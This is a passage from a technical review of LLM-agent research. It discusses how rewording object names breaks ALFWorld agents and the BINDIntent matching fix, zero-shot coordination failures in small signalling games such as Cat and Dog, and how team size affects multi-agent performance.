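Kim and colleagues tested whether the models failed with new nouns because they didn't know the synonyms, or had lost that knowledge in fine-tuning. They asked each model to match 111 of the new names to a list of all 82 object types, where guessing would get 1.2% right. The 7-billion-parameter models got nearly 80% right and the 1.5-billion-parameter models about half. Fine-tuning made almost no difference.

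The missing 20% still matters, because most goals name two things. An agent that recognises each name 78% of the time recognises both about 61% of the time. Multiplying this by the GiGPO agent's 89% success rate with familiar nouns gives an expected success rate of roughly 54%. The agent actually succeeded 12% of the time, so missing knowledge can explain a good part of the loss but not most of it.

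From the game records, Kim and colleagues also computed how often agents took the target object at steps where it was in view and they hadn't yet taken it. Fine-tuned agents did so more than 90% of the time with the original names, but 20% to 56% of the time with synonyms. For example, an agent looking for a novel would find the book, leave it on the table, and go on searching.

This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one bad game can add dozens of misses. An agent that took the book the first time it saw it in nine games, then ignored it 20 times in a tenth, would score 9 out of 29, or 31%. But the low success rates show that the agents failed in most games.

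The misses also can't be independent. If each sighting gave a fresh 20% chance of taking the book, the agent would take it within ten sightings 89% of the time. An agent that doesn't connect "novel" with "book" at one step is likely to fail at the next step for the same reason. The formula for compounding errors therefore describes these results badly. For a 20-step game, a fall from 95.8% to 12.1% would imply that the error rate rose from 0.2% to 10% at every step. The agent failed to link one word to one object, but it could still move around, open drawers and carry things as well as before.

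### Waiting before matching a word to an object

Kim and colleagues' remedy, BINDIntent, supplies that link with ordinary code and leaves the agent unchanged. It is difficult to decide when to make the link. If the goal mentions a novel and the agent has seen a book, the user may have meant the book, or an object called "novel" may be in a drawer the agent hasn't opened.

Before the game starts, the code picks out the noun phrases in the goal, such as "novel" and "end table". During the game, it records the names of objects the agent has seen. It compares each noun phrase with these names using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words get similar lists. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so identical words have distance 0.

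The code then accepts a name as a candidate at step t only if its distance from the user's word is at most 0.04 × t. At the start only exact matches qualify, and looser matches qualify as t increases. If "novel" and "book" are 0.3 apart, "book" becomes a candidate at step 8.

Next it estimates how likely the best match so far is to remain the best. Let k be the number of places the agent knows about but hasn't looked into, such as closed drawers. Let p be the probability that an unseen object would be a worse match than the current one. The code estimates p by fitting a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the distances of the candidates so far. Treating each unexplored place as one chance of finding something better gives

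P = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and ten places left, P is 0.35. With three left it is 0.73, and with none left it is 1.

Finally, the code commits at random, with the probability at each step set so that the total chance of having committed by then equals the highest P so far. If P rises from 0.35 to 0.73 in one step and the code has not yet committed, the chance that it commits at that step is (0.73 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 58%. Once it commits, the code replaces "novel" with "book" in the goal and passes the new goal to the agent.

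These are the success rates of the GiGPO agent with 7 billion parameters, with BINDIntent and with two simpler methods:

| Method | Only the request reworded | Extra word | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Use the closest name seen so far, without waiting | 62.5 | 58.7 | 41.9 |
| Ask the agent's own model at every step | 86.7 | 87.6 | 23.9 |
| BINDIntent | 88.9 | 86.8 | 57.6 |

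Matching without waiting helps with synonyms but ruins many goals that needed no rewording, because the code replaces a correct word before the agent has found the object. BINDIntent avoids nearly all of these mistakes and takes only 0.38 milliseconds per step. Across the eight fine-tuned agents, it raised success with new nouns by 17.5 to 49.1 points.

Most of the method's benefit seems to come from the gradually loosening limit. When Kim and colleagues left unexplored places out of the calculation, so that the code committed as soon as it had a candidate, the GiGPO agent's overall success rate only fell from 77.4% to 77.2%. The agent did better with new nouns and worse with the original ones. A much simpler version of the method might therefore work almost as well.

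The larger prompted models gained less. Mistral Small rose from 44.2% to 56.5% with new nouns, but lost 2.8 points where the nouns were unchanged. In ScienceWorld, four fine-tuned agents gained 7 to 10 points with new nouns. The method does not address questions and hints.

### Is this already a shared vocabulary?

The code resembles a concept library in a small way. It translates the user's words into ALFWorld's fixed set of object names, so the agent finds the same name in its goal, its observations and its commands. This is grounding in the sense of the first section. But the code falls well short of a concept library because it covers only objects, not relations or actions, starts from an empty list in every game, and gives the agent nothing from which to compose a plan.

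The experiment is still close to the comparison needed to test the claim about symbols, because the same agents played the same games under the same rewordings with and without the translation. The gap in the GiGPO agent's success between the best and worst of the table's three paraphrase groups was 77 points without BINDIntent and 31 points with it. For Mistral Small, the gap was 32 points without it and 17 with it. Apart from the small losses with unchanged nouns, this resembles outcome X in the first section, where named concepts make an agent both better and more stable.

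But the two conditions did not use the same information. The word embeddings in BINDIntent come partly from ConceptNet, a database that records which words are synonyms. Replacing these embeddings with ones from a general-purpose text model cut the gains with new nouns by about half. The GiGPO agent gained even less when its own model chose from the same list of names. So a good part of the benefit came from better information about synonyms, and a list of names alone was not enough to produce the full gains.

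The agents without BINDIntent also provide evidence against the stronger claim that symbolic actions alone make an agent stable under rewording. Their commands, such as "take book 3 from diningtable 1", are already symbolic, but rewording still affected these agents because the weak point was the earlier step of translating the user's words into commands.

Systems with more elaborate symbols also depend on that translation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to act on a short summary of its progress. A tracker, which is ordinary code with rules for each environment, writes the summary at every step. In ALFWorld, the summary lists the target object, whether the agent is holding it, the destination, and the places already checked. The agent completed 89.6% of the ALFWorld tasks it hadn't trained on. But the tracker takes the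 target from the user's instruction, so if its rules don't match a reworded name, the summary could be wrong or incomplete.

When the translation fails, symbols can make the outcome worse. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that receives a series of requests. A matching program links each request to a step in a record of the task, and another program, the gate, tells the agent whether that step is already done or blocked. To test this with unfamiliar wording, the paper uses requests rephrased by a separate model. When the matching program picks the wrong step, the gate can report that a step is done when the agent still has to do it. The agent then skips the step, and under strict scoring that one omission fails the whole task. An agent without the gate might have understood the request.

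### Rates that move while the kind of behaviour stays the same

When an agent has no definite goal, rewording its prompt can change how often it does something without changing what it does. *Read and Ignore* includes a larger rewording test than the pilot in the first section. The agents had a folder of public-service records and no set task. The test used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with four prompt phrasings, such as "do what you want" and "you have no assigned task", and four scenarios. Each model ran ten times for each combination of phrasing and scenario.

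The content of the files didn't depend on the phrasing. Every file Llama wrote was boilerplate, such as a "hello world" note, while the files Qwen wrote agreed with the records. The production rate, the share of runs in which an agent creates something or gives itself a task, varied much more. For Llama it ranged from 30% to 100%, although even an empty file counts as production.

Some of that range is noise. When the researchers repeated 15 of Llama's runs with the same prompt and random seeds, its production rate went from 53% to 100%. Wording probably matters too. Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs after "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 after "There is currently no task for you to complete." The first wording gave the lower rate in all four scenarios, which would be unlikely if only noise were involved.

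*HumanStudy-Bench* is the main evidence that wording matters less than agent design, though it tested wording on only two models and two studies. DeepSeek V3.2 varied by 8.8 and 4.1 points, and Mistral Nemo by 2.5 and 1.9. Rewriting the study materials instead of the agent's prompt also made little difference, lowering average scores by at most 4.4 points.

Two features of the benchmark help keep these numbers low. Its score depends on the statistics of a whole simulated sample (256 participants in one study and 468 in the other), so changed answers can cancel out. An odd answer also spoils only one data point, whereas in ALFWorld an agent that ignores the book fails the game. The designs differ in content, from no identity to an age, a job and a life story, which makes their large effect less surprising.

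In ALFWorld, by contrast, new nouns in the goals affected the 7-billion-parameter agents more than the choice of training algorithm did. The choice among four algorithms made a difference of 20 points on the original goals, while new nouns lowered each agent's score by at least 56 points.

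## Renaming the actions in a two-player coordination game

In ALFWorld, new nouns confused agents that worked alone. When an agent has a partner, names also matter because both can use them to coordinate, just as two people who have to pick the same lever without talking may both pick the red one. Renaming the actions can therefore change what a sensible agent does, even when the rewards stay the same.

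Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford tested this with very small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In zero-shot coordination, agents built separately by different people have to work together the first time they meet, without practising or exchanging messages. Their developers may agree beforehand on general principles, but not on how to play a particular game.

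### Cat and Dog

The main game comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Alice and Bob stand on either side of a wall. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and makes one move. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall, or bail out. Bob then names the animal or bails out. They share the reward.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint reward |
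|---|---|---|
| Bails out | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall (cost 5) | Names the animal he can now see | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Light on or off | Guesses right | 10 |
| Light on or off | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Light on or off | Bails out | 0.5 |

Let p be the chance that Bob reads Alice's signal as she meant it. If he acts on it, signalling pays on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Signalling beats the sure 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. But two codes work equally well, since "on" can mean either cat or dog. With a stranger who might use either code, p is 0.5 and signalling yields 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall. By the same calculation, Bob should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure, since bailing out gives him 0.5. If Bob is cautious, signalling is even less attractive to Alice.

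Hu and colleagues use the term "grounded information" for what Bob learns from seeing the animal. What he learns from the light depends on a convention, an agreement about what a signal means. Hu and colleagues found that networks trained together develop conventions that differ unpredictably from one training run to the next, so a network can do very well with its training partner and badly with a new one.

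Hayler and colleagues first tested what they call text agents, which are prompt-driven policies as defined in the first section. The model receives the rules, its role and the history so far, and answers with a move. The researchers told the agent in its prompt that it would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

Even so, pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, noted that neither code was better, and chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

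Each model was given the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not learn from it which animal it was. When Grok played both roles, it averaged −0.75 over 100 games, about what coin tosses would earn. The models may do this because each call to a text agent shows it only one animal, so it can use "on means cat" in one call and "on means dog" in another. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it.

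### The same payoffs in other words

Hayler and colleagues then changed the game's wording without changing the payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off. In another, the whole description was in German.

With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B bailed out more often as Alice, and even more often with the German text. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini sent uninformative signals in every version.

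Both changes are payoff-equivalent in the sense used by *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026): every old action matches exactly one new action, and every combination of actions has the same payoff as before. For a lone agent, any systematic change in behaviour would therefore be a defect. Here it is not necessarily one, because p depends on how the partner reads the words. Turning a light on is an act and leaving it off is the default, so "on" and "off" hint at a natural code, which "red" and "blue" don't. Without that hint p is lower, and a careful Alice should remove the wall more often, as the GPT models did.

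That defence doesn't cover the other models, because Qwen3-14B and OLMo moved in the opposite direction after the same change of words. Alice also has no good reason, in any language, to bail out for a payoff of 1 when she could remove the wall for a payoff of 5, provided Bob can name an animal in front of him. So at least some of these shifts are defects.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) hints that such defects arise more in how a model chooses an action than in what it believes about its opponent. In repeated games with two actions called A and B, the paper swapped the letters and also tried Z and Y. The model's beliefs about its opponent, as measured from its internal states and its statements, hardly changed. But the model leaned towards the action called A, even when A was listed second.

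Larger changes to the story have had much larger effects, at least in older models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read GPT-4's results from the charts of an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 games presented as a business meeting and in about 296 of 300 presented as a talk between friends. The payoffs were identical, but people might expect a friend to cooperate, so the story changed more than the names.

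### A partner that is a copy

In a third version, Hayler and colleagues told the model that it was playing with "an identical instance of yourself". This adds information, so a change in behaviour is not in itself a defect. If a model always uses the same code, its copy will read the signal correctly, so p is close to 1 and signalling earns 10. Gemini 3 Pro already managed this in the original game by consistently using "on" for cat.

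The other models behaved as if they had such a code when they didn't, and a sentence that should have made coordination easier made it worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. With 100 trials per situation, this drop is too large to be noise. Qwen3-14B and OLMo dropped from over 95% to around 50% when they saw a dog. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of bailing out.

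Telling models how similar their partner is affects different models very differently. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, before a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Each setting had only ten trials, but most of these differences are far too large to be chance. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, also found that models changed how much they contributed to a shared pot when told they were playing against themselves.

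Cat and Dog requires more of a model's copies than the prisoner's dilemma, where both copies only have to make the same choice. In Cat and Dog, the model also has to choose a different signal for each animal and interpret those signals the same way when it plays Bob.

### More reasoning and stronger models

More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini, paired with a copy of itself, averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Its written reasoning showed that scores fell because, when it reasoned longer, it more often made up a convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues report the same for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at those effort levels each have a standard error of about 1, so they don't show a clear trend.

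Larger models gave the opposite result. This is how often they removed the wall as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly with more reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol, even at high effort, removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than the small Qwen3-14B. Newer Claude and GPT models now exist, and these results aren't enough to predict how they would do.

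A model might fail because it reasons badly about what its partner believes, or because it never notices that no convention exists, and Cat and Dog cannot distinguish between these causes. The models also seemed strongly averse to losing 5 points to remove the wall, and some of their written reasoning reads like an excuse for avoiding that loss.

### Nine small games and a simplified Hanabi

The failures also occur in games other than Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues ran two models as text agents in nine games, with the same model in both roles. The table shows the share of games that ended in a coordination failure, meaning a reward at or below a threshold set for each game (0 in Cat and Dog).

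| Game | The difficulty | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Two equal codes and a safe option | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Building a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| The same with permuted signals | Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Only one code always earns the maximum | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Two equal codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% |
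| Brittle Bridge | The bridge collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Two players must pass where only one fits | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Many equally good cells to meet on | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Picking the same lever when each player sees different numbers | 2% | 2% |

The researchers count seven of the nine as failing because they think agents should almost never fail in games this simple. This standard is strict, since Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions is two games out of 50.

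They also describe success in these games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world. It is clearly not sufficient, but whether it is necessary is more debatable, since many real agents can message each other, which these games forbid. The claim of necessity fits best where messages are impractical. The tunnel game, for example, imitates a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first.

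The same kind of failure appeared in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in rising order. This version has three colours, three numbers, one life and a maximum score of 9. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s, intending it to play the newer one because the older one duplicated a 1 already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner hints only at cards worth playing, so it played the older card. That lost the team's only life and left it with a score of 0. The text agents scored well below the 7.7 points that trained networks achieve.

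In full Hanabi, playing with an unfamiliar partner did not make scores collapse. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the best of which averaged about 15 points out of 25. Pairs of different models scored between what each model achieved with copies of itself. But a misread hint did much less damage in this setup than in the small version, because a team kept its points after losing its last life and the best agents received a computed list of what each hidden card could still be.

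### Programs instead of single moves

Hayler and colleagues also tested code agents, which read the rules once and write a program for each role before the game starts. The programs then play without the model. A developer can read the policy in the code, whereas a text agent's policy shows only in its moves.

Self-play tests a program for Alice with the program for Bob that the model wrote alongside it. Cross-play tests it with a partner written independently. For two agents i and j,

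cross-play score = ½ × (Alice by i with Bob by j + Alice by j with Bob by i)

Suppose one model writes "if cat, light on; if dog, light off" for Alice and the matching rule for Bob, and another model writes the reverse. Both pairs of programs are short, clear and free of bugs, and each pair earns 10 in self-play. If Alice from one pair plays with Bob from the other, Bob is wrong every time, and the cross-play score is −10.

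The measured scores in Cat and Dog look much like this:

| Model that wrote the programs | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

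The same-model scores are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. But the fall from 9.75 to −0.51 is not in doubt, and it would not have shown up if each program had been tested only with its own partner.

The models often chose their codes by putting words in order. Some matched cat with "on" because they put both first. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which puts "off" first and matches it with cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

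The tunnel game shows the same problem with movement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that the player heading right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one that this player goes first. Either rule gets both players through in six turns if both follow it. If they follow different rules, either both wait or both try to enter. Someone with both programs could find the clash in a minute, which is a real advantage over text agents, but in zero-shot coordination neither developer has the other's program. A readable policy lets people see a convention but doesn't ensure that both players use the same one, and the same would apply to a readable plan made of named actions.

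Writing both roles in one call forces a model to be consistent with itself. Grok scored 10 in self-play as a code agent and −0.75 as a text agent, but this comparison isn't fair, because one call wrote both halves of the program, while the text agent answered Alice's and Bob's prompts separately. Pairing two programs from separate calls to the same model gives a fairer comparison, and the code agents still scored higher in Cat and Dog, at 3.33 against −0.75 for Grok and 9.54 against 4.50 for GPT-5.2.

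The researchers nonetheless judge text agents to be more sensible than code agents, though they warn that the two set-ups are not directly comparable. Their clearest example is the Hint-Guess game, where one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand. A person who wants to indicate a 1C and holds a 1C will show it. Text agents usually did the same and played about as well as humans. Code agents tended to sort both hands and match cards by position, an arbitrary system that a partner was unlikely to share.

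### Names that help

Names can also make coordination possible. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal it with action A or C. The two possible codes are equally good, and a safe option scores 8 out of 10. Hayler and colleagues' code agents mostly matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 in cross-play between models. A method that ignores names would have to take the safe option and score 8.

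The original Tiny Hanabi has slightly different payoffs, and only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10. Some models chose the code with the best payoffs, others followed alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48. The names were as clear as before, but the payoffs now gave models a good reason to choose a different code from the one the names suggested.

Several other experiments show models using names well. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models succeeded 85% of the time in a game where two players have to choose the same one of two options, against 50% for random choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as others. The models often matched or beat human groups, though humans did clearly better on one of the two question sets, where the obvious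 answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help here either. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item in a randomly ordered list.

These results are compatible with the failures in Cat and Dog. When there is no safe option, a player loses nothing by choosing the most obvious name, even if it is only slightly more obvious than the others. In Cat and Dog, a player also has to judge whether the name is obvious enough to bring p above 0.75. The models are fairly good at finding a likely meeting point but poor at judging how likely it is.

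### Shared principles in ordinary language

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that separate developers agree to put in their agents' prompts. They adapted the idea from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), in which developers of trained networks agree in advance on a learning rule instead of a policy.

The researchers wrote the first definition by hand, instructing the agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. They gave two tests for this: whether a different, equivalent signalling code could replace the one being used, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall passes, but signalling with the light fails the first test because "on" could just as well mean the other animal.

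With this definition in the prompt, text agents removed the wall consistently. In one experiment, four models played every combination of roles, with five games per combination. The 16 combinations averaged 3.3 points without help, and every one scored exactly 5 with the definition. Giving worked examples from three other games instead of the definition raised the average from 3.3 to 4.3, but with so few games that gain could be noise. The definition also removed most of the effect of reasoning effort. With it, GPT-5 mini scored between 4.47 and 4.92 at all three effort levels.

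However, Cat and Dog makes the definition look better than it is, because the definition's first test almost states the answer to that game. Results elsewhere are mixed. The next table gives average scores for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent in self-play, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Game | Without the definition | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 (34%) | 0.97 (3%) |
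| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 (4%) | 50.00 (0%) |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 (14%) | −15.86 (30%) |

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players could build a code during the first rounds and use it for the rest. The definition made them take the safe option in all ten rounds, which ended the failures but lost them nearly half the points. On the bridge, the agents stopped causing damaging collapses, but each often waited for the other to step on first. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and think it is better than relying on brittle codes. But giving up 46 points per game to avoid failing in one game out of 25 is worthwhile only if that failure would be a disaster.

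The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. In Tiny Hanabi, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 10% to 18%. Neither this definition nor the one described next improved the scores in small Hanabi.

Code agents gained less from the definition. In Cat and Dog, their cross-play score between models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. The definition also led them to the same choice in a game where one lever gives a slightly higher reward and another has a big red arrow. It did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play in any other game. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered cross-play from 9.53 to 7.10, below the reward for the safe option, because it discouraged the models from using a code that nearly all of them would have shared.

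The researchers also had a program search for a better definition, starting with five one-sentence definitions. In each of 20 rounds, it picks a good one and has GPT-5.4 add, remove or reword a principle. A second model call, the critic, then checks programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast against the new definition and rewrites those that violate it. If the rewritten programs do better in cross-play on one game, the search tests the definition more fully on two games, Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. It keeps a definition unless another is at least as good on both games and better on one.

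The winner is a single sentence that tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid ones that work only if the partner guesses a particular unstated reason. It is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten text, and it improved Grok's results as a text agent, although the search had used only code agents. Pairs of programs from different models improved modestly, but pairs from the same model did not improve if the search hadn't used that model.

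Aharon and colleagues found a comparable effect with an even simpler prompt. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above, while asking for the most noticeable option barely changed it.

A coordination-friendly definition is a direct alternative to a shared symbolic vocabulary, because both give separate agents something in common. A vocabulary could do better in Cat and Dog, because if both agents had a library in which an action called ShowCat means "light on", p would be close to 1 and they would earn 10 instead of 5. But someone has to write that entry for this game and get every developer to adopt it, and the next game needs another. Developers would have to agree on a definition only once for all games, though agents using it give up codes they could have shared. Hayler and colleagues did not test a symbolic library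 or repeat the red and blue, German or identical-copy versions with the definition in the prompt. The definition ought to help in those versions, since removing the wall works whatever the lights are called.

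## From one agent to two, and from three to six

Agents in the last section's games could not send messages, which made it hard for two of them to agree on what a signal meant. Letting agents talk helps less than one might expect. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had 32 models solve small mazes alone and then in conversation with a copy of themselves, and nearly all did worse with the copy.

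### Two halves of a map

The mazes are six-by-six grids. Each agent gets a map on which question marks hide about half the cells, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents write to each other for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. A model working alone gets both maps, so it has the same information as the pair. The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents cover. If that route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75.

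In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent described its map in (row, column) coordinates without stating the order, and the second used (column, row). The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1, 2), the first accepted this, although its own map showed that cell as open.

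An agreed notation would prevent this mix-up, which is a good argument for a shared vocabulary. But the benchmark leaves the format open by design, so its results don't show how much of the gap a fixed notation would close. The first Grok-3 agent had also misreported a hidden cell as open, a kind of mistake that no notation corrects.

Davidson and colleagues instead had a stronger model write the first two to eight turns before a weaker one took over, which closed much of the gap. The early turns may matter because they settle the notation, though a stronger model probably also chooses better first moves.

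Going from one agent to two also changes the task, because the pair has to negotiate every move, while the single model could review its whole solution. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six sets of more realistic tasks. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same.

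Whether a team helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, agents working under a coordinating agent succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for one agent. In a Minecraft crafting task, agents that worked separately and pooled their results succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one agent. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, the change in success rate relative to one agent was −0.3%.

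The difference makes sense because several agents can read a company's filings and the news about it at the same time, but crafting steps have to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

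The number of agents had no detectable effect of its own in the main analysis, where no team had more than four. Teams tended to help less on tasks that one agent already solved more than about 45% of the time, but this pattern is less certain than it looks because the data come from only six benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with one, three, five, seven and nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals.

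All sizes had the same total budget, so each member of a larger team had less of it. Communication also used up more, because the number of turns grew faster than the team. For n agents, the researchers fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, although the figure for six is extrapolated beyond the curve's data. With a fixed token budget, each turn in the six-agent team would get only about a third as many tokens as in the three-agent team.

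### Three or six agents in a crafting game

*COOP²* measures time instead of tokens. It compares teams of three and six agents in two games, and all the agents use symbolic actions. The main game is MA-Crafter, a two-dimensional world in which agents gather materials and make the tools they need to gather the next materials.

| Material | Tool needed | Agents needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | None | 1 | 1 |
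| Stone | Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 10 |
| Coal | Wooden pickaxe | 2 | 25 |
| Iron | Stone pickaxe | 3 | 25 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 3 | 80 |

To collect iron, three agents with stone pickaxes must stand within one step of it and collect in the same time step. A team of three needs everyone for this, while a team of six has three agents to spare.

Each agent's model writes a plan from eight symbolic actions. A plan might be navigate(tree, 4), then collect(wood). Ordinary code finds the path to tree 4 and makes the moves.

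A game ends after a set number of steps or a set amount of real time, whichever comes first. The game world pauses until every agent has a plan, so time spent thinking and talking reduces the number of steps a team can take.

The experiment used GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. Agents planned alone, followed a leader, or spoke in a chain, where each waits for the earlier speakers before it adds its own message. These are the mean scores and standard deviations over five runs:

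| Model and structure | 3 agents | 6 agents | Change ÷ its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, alone | 809 ± 406 | 691 ± 304 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, leader | 267 ± 174 | 230 ± 167 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, chain | 182 ± 85 | 35 ± 15 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, alone | 147 ± 142 | 87 ± 35 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, leader | 39 ± 24 | 142 ± 89 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, chain | 29 ± 6 | 27 ± 6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout, alone | 30 ± 8 | 33 ± 8 | +0.4 |
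| Llama-4-Scout, leader | 24 ± 7 | 51 ± 7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout, chain | 18 ± 6 | 20 ± 12 | +0.2 |

The last column follows from the other two. If s₃ and s₆ are the standard deviations at the two sizes, then

standard error of the change = √((s₃² + s₆²) ÷ 5)

For GPT-5.4 planning alone, the standard error is about 227 points, nearly twice the fall of 118, so chance could easily explain the fall. In the chain, the fall is 147 points and the standard error is 38. Chance alone would produce a change that large, relative to its standard error, only about 2% of the time. The rise for GPT-5.4-mini under a leader is borderline, but the smaller rise for Llama-4-Scout is clear because its runs varied so little.

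The results in the other six settings don't show that those teams were stable. For GPT-5.4 planning alone, even a drop by half would have been less than two standard errors.

### Less time or worse teamwork?

*COOP²* attributes the lower score of six GPT-5.4 agents planning alone to competition for the same resources. Its results give little support for this, because the score per step rose from 8.2 to 9.9 while the number of steps fell from 100 to 68. A simpler explanation is that six agents more often have to wait for one of them to finish planning, so they complete fewer steps.

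A chain makes the delay worse because the agents take turns. If each agent needs ten seconds, a round takes half a minute with three agents and a minute with six. The delay shows clearly in GPT-5.4's steps in the chain, which fell from 54 with three agents to 21 with six, with standard deviations below 4 at both sizes.

The score per step also fell, from 3.4 to 1.6. If it had stayed at 3.4, six agents would have scored about 71 in their 21 steps, instead of 35. So the lost steps account for the fall from 182 to 71, and the lower score per step accounts for the fall from 71 to 35.

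Even that remainder may not come from worse teamwork. Teams must start with low-value wood and can only reach more valuable materials later, so a team that runs out of time after 21 steps will have a low average however well it cooperates. The larger team's attempts to collect materials went better. *COOP²* measures how far each attempt falls short of its requirements, where 0 means the agents met them fully. The average shortfall in position dropped from 0.37 to 0.25, and the shortfall in tools and other prerequisites from 0.07 to 0. However, the larger team may have attempted easier materials. Comparing both teams' scores at step 21 would be a fairer test of their teamwork.

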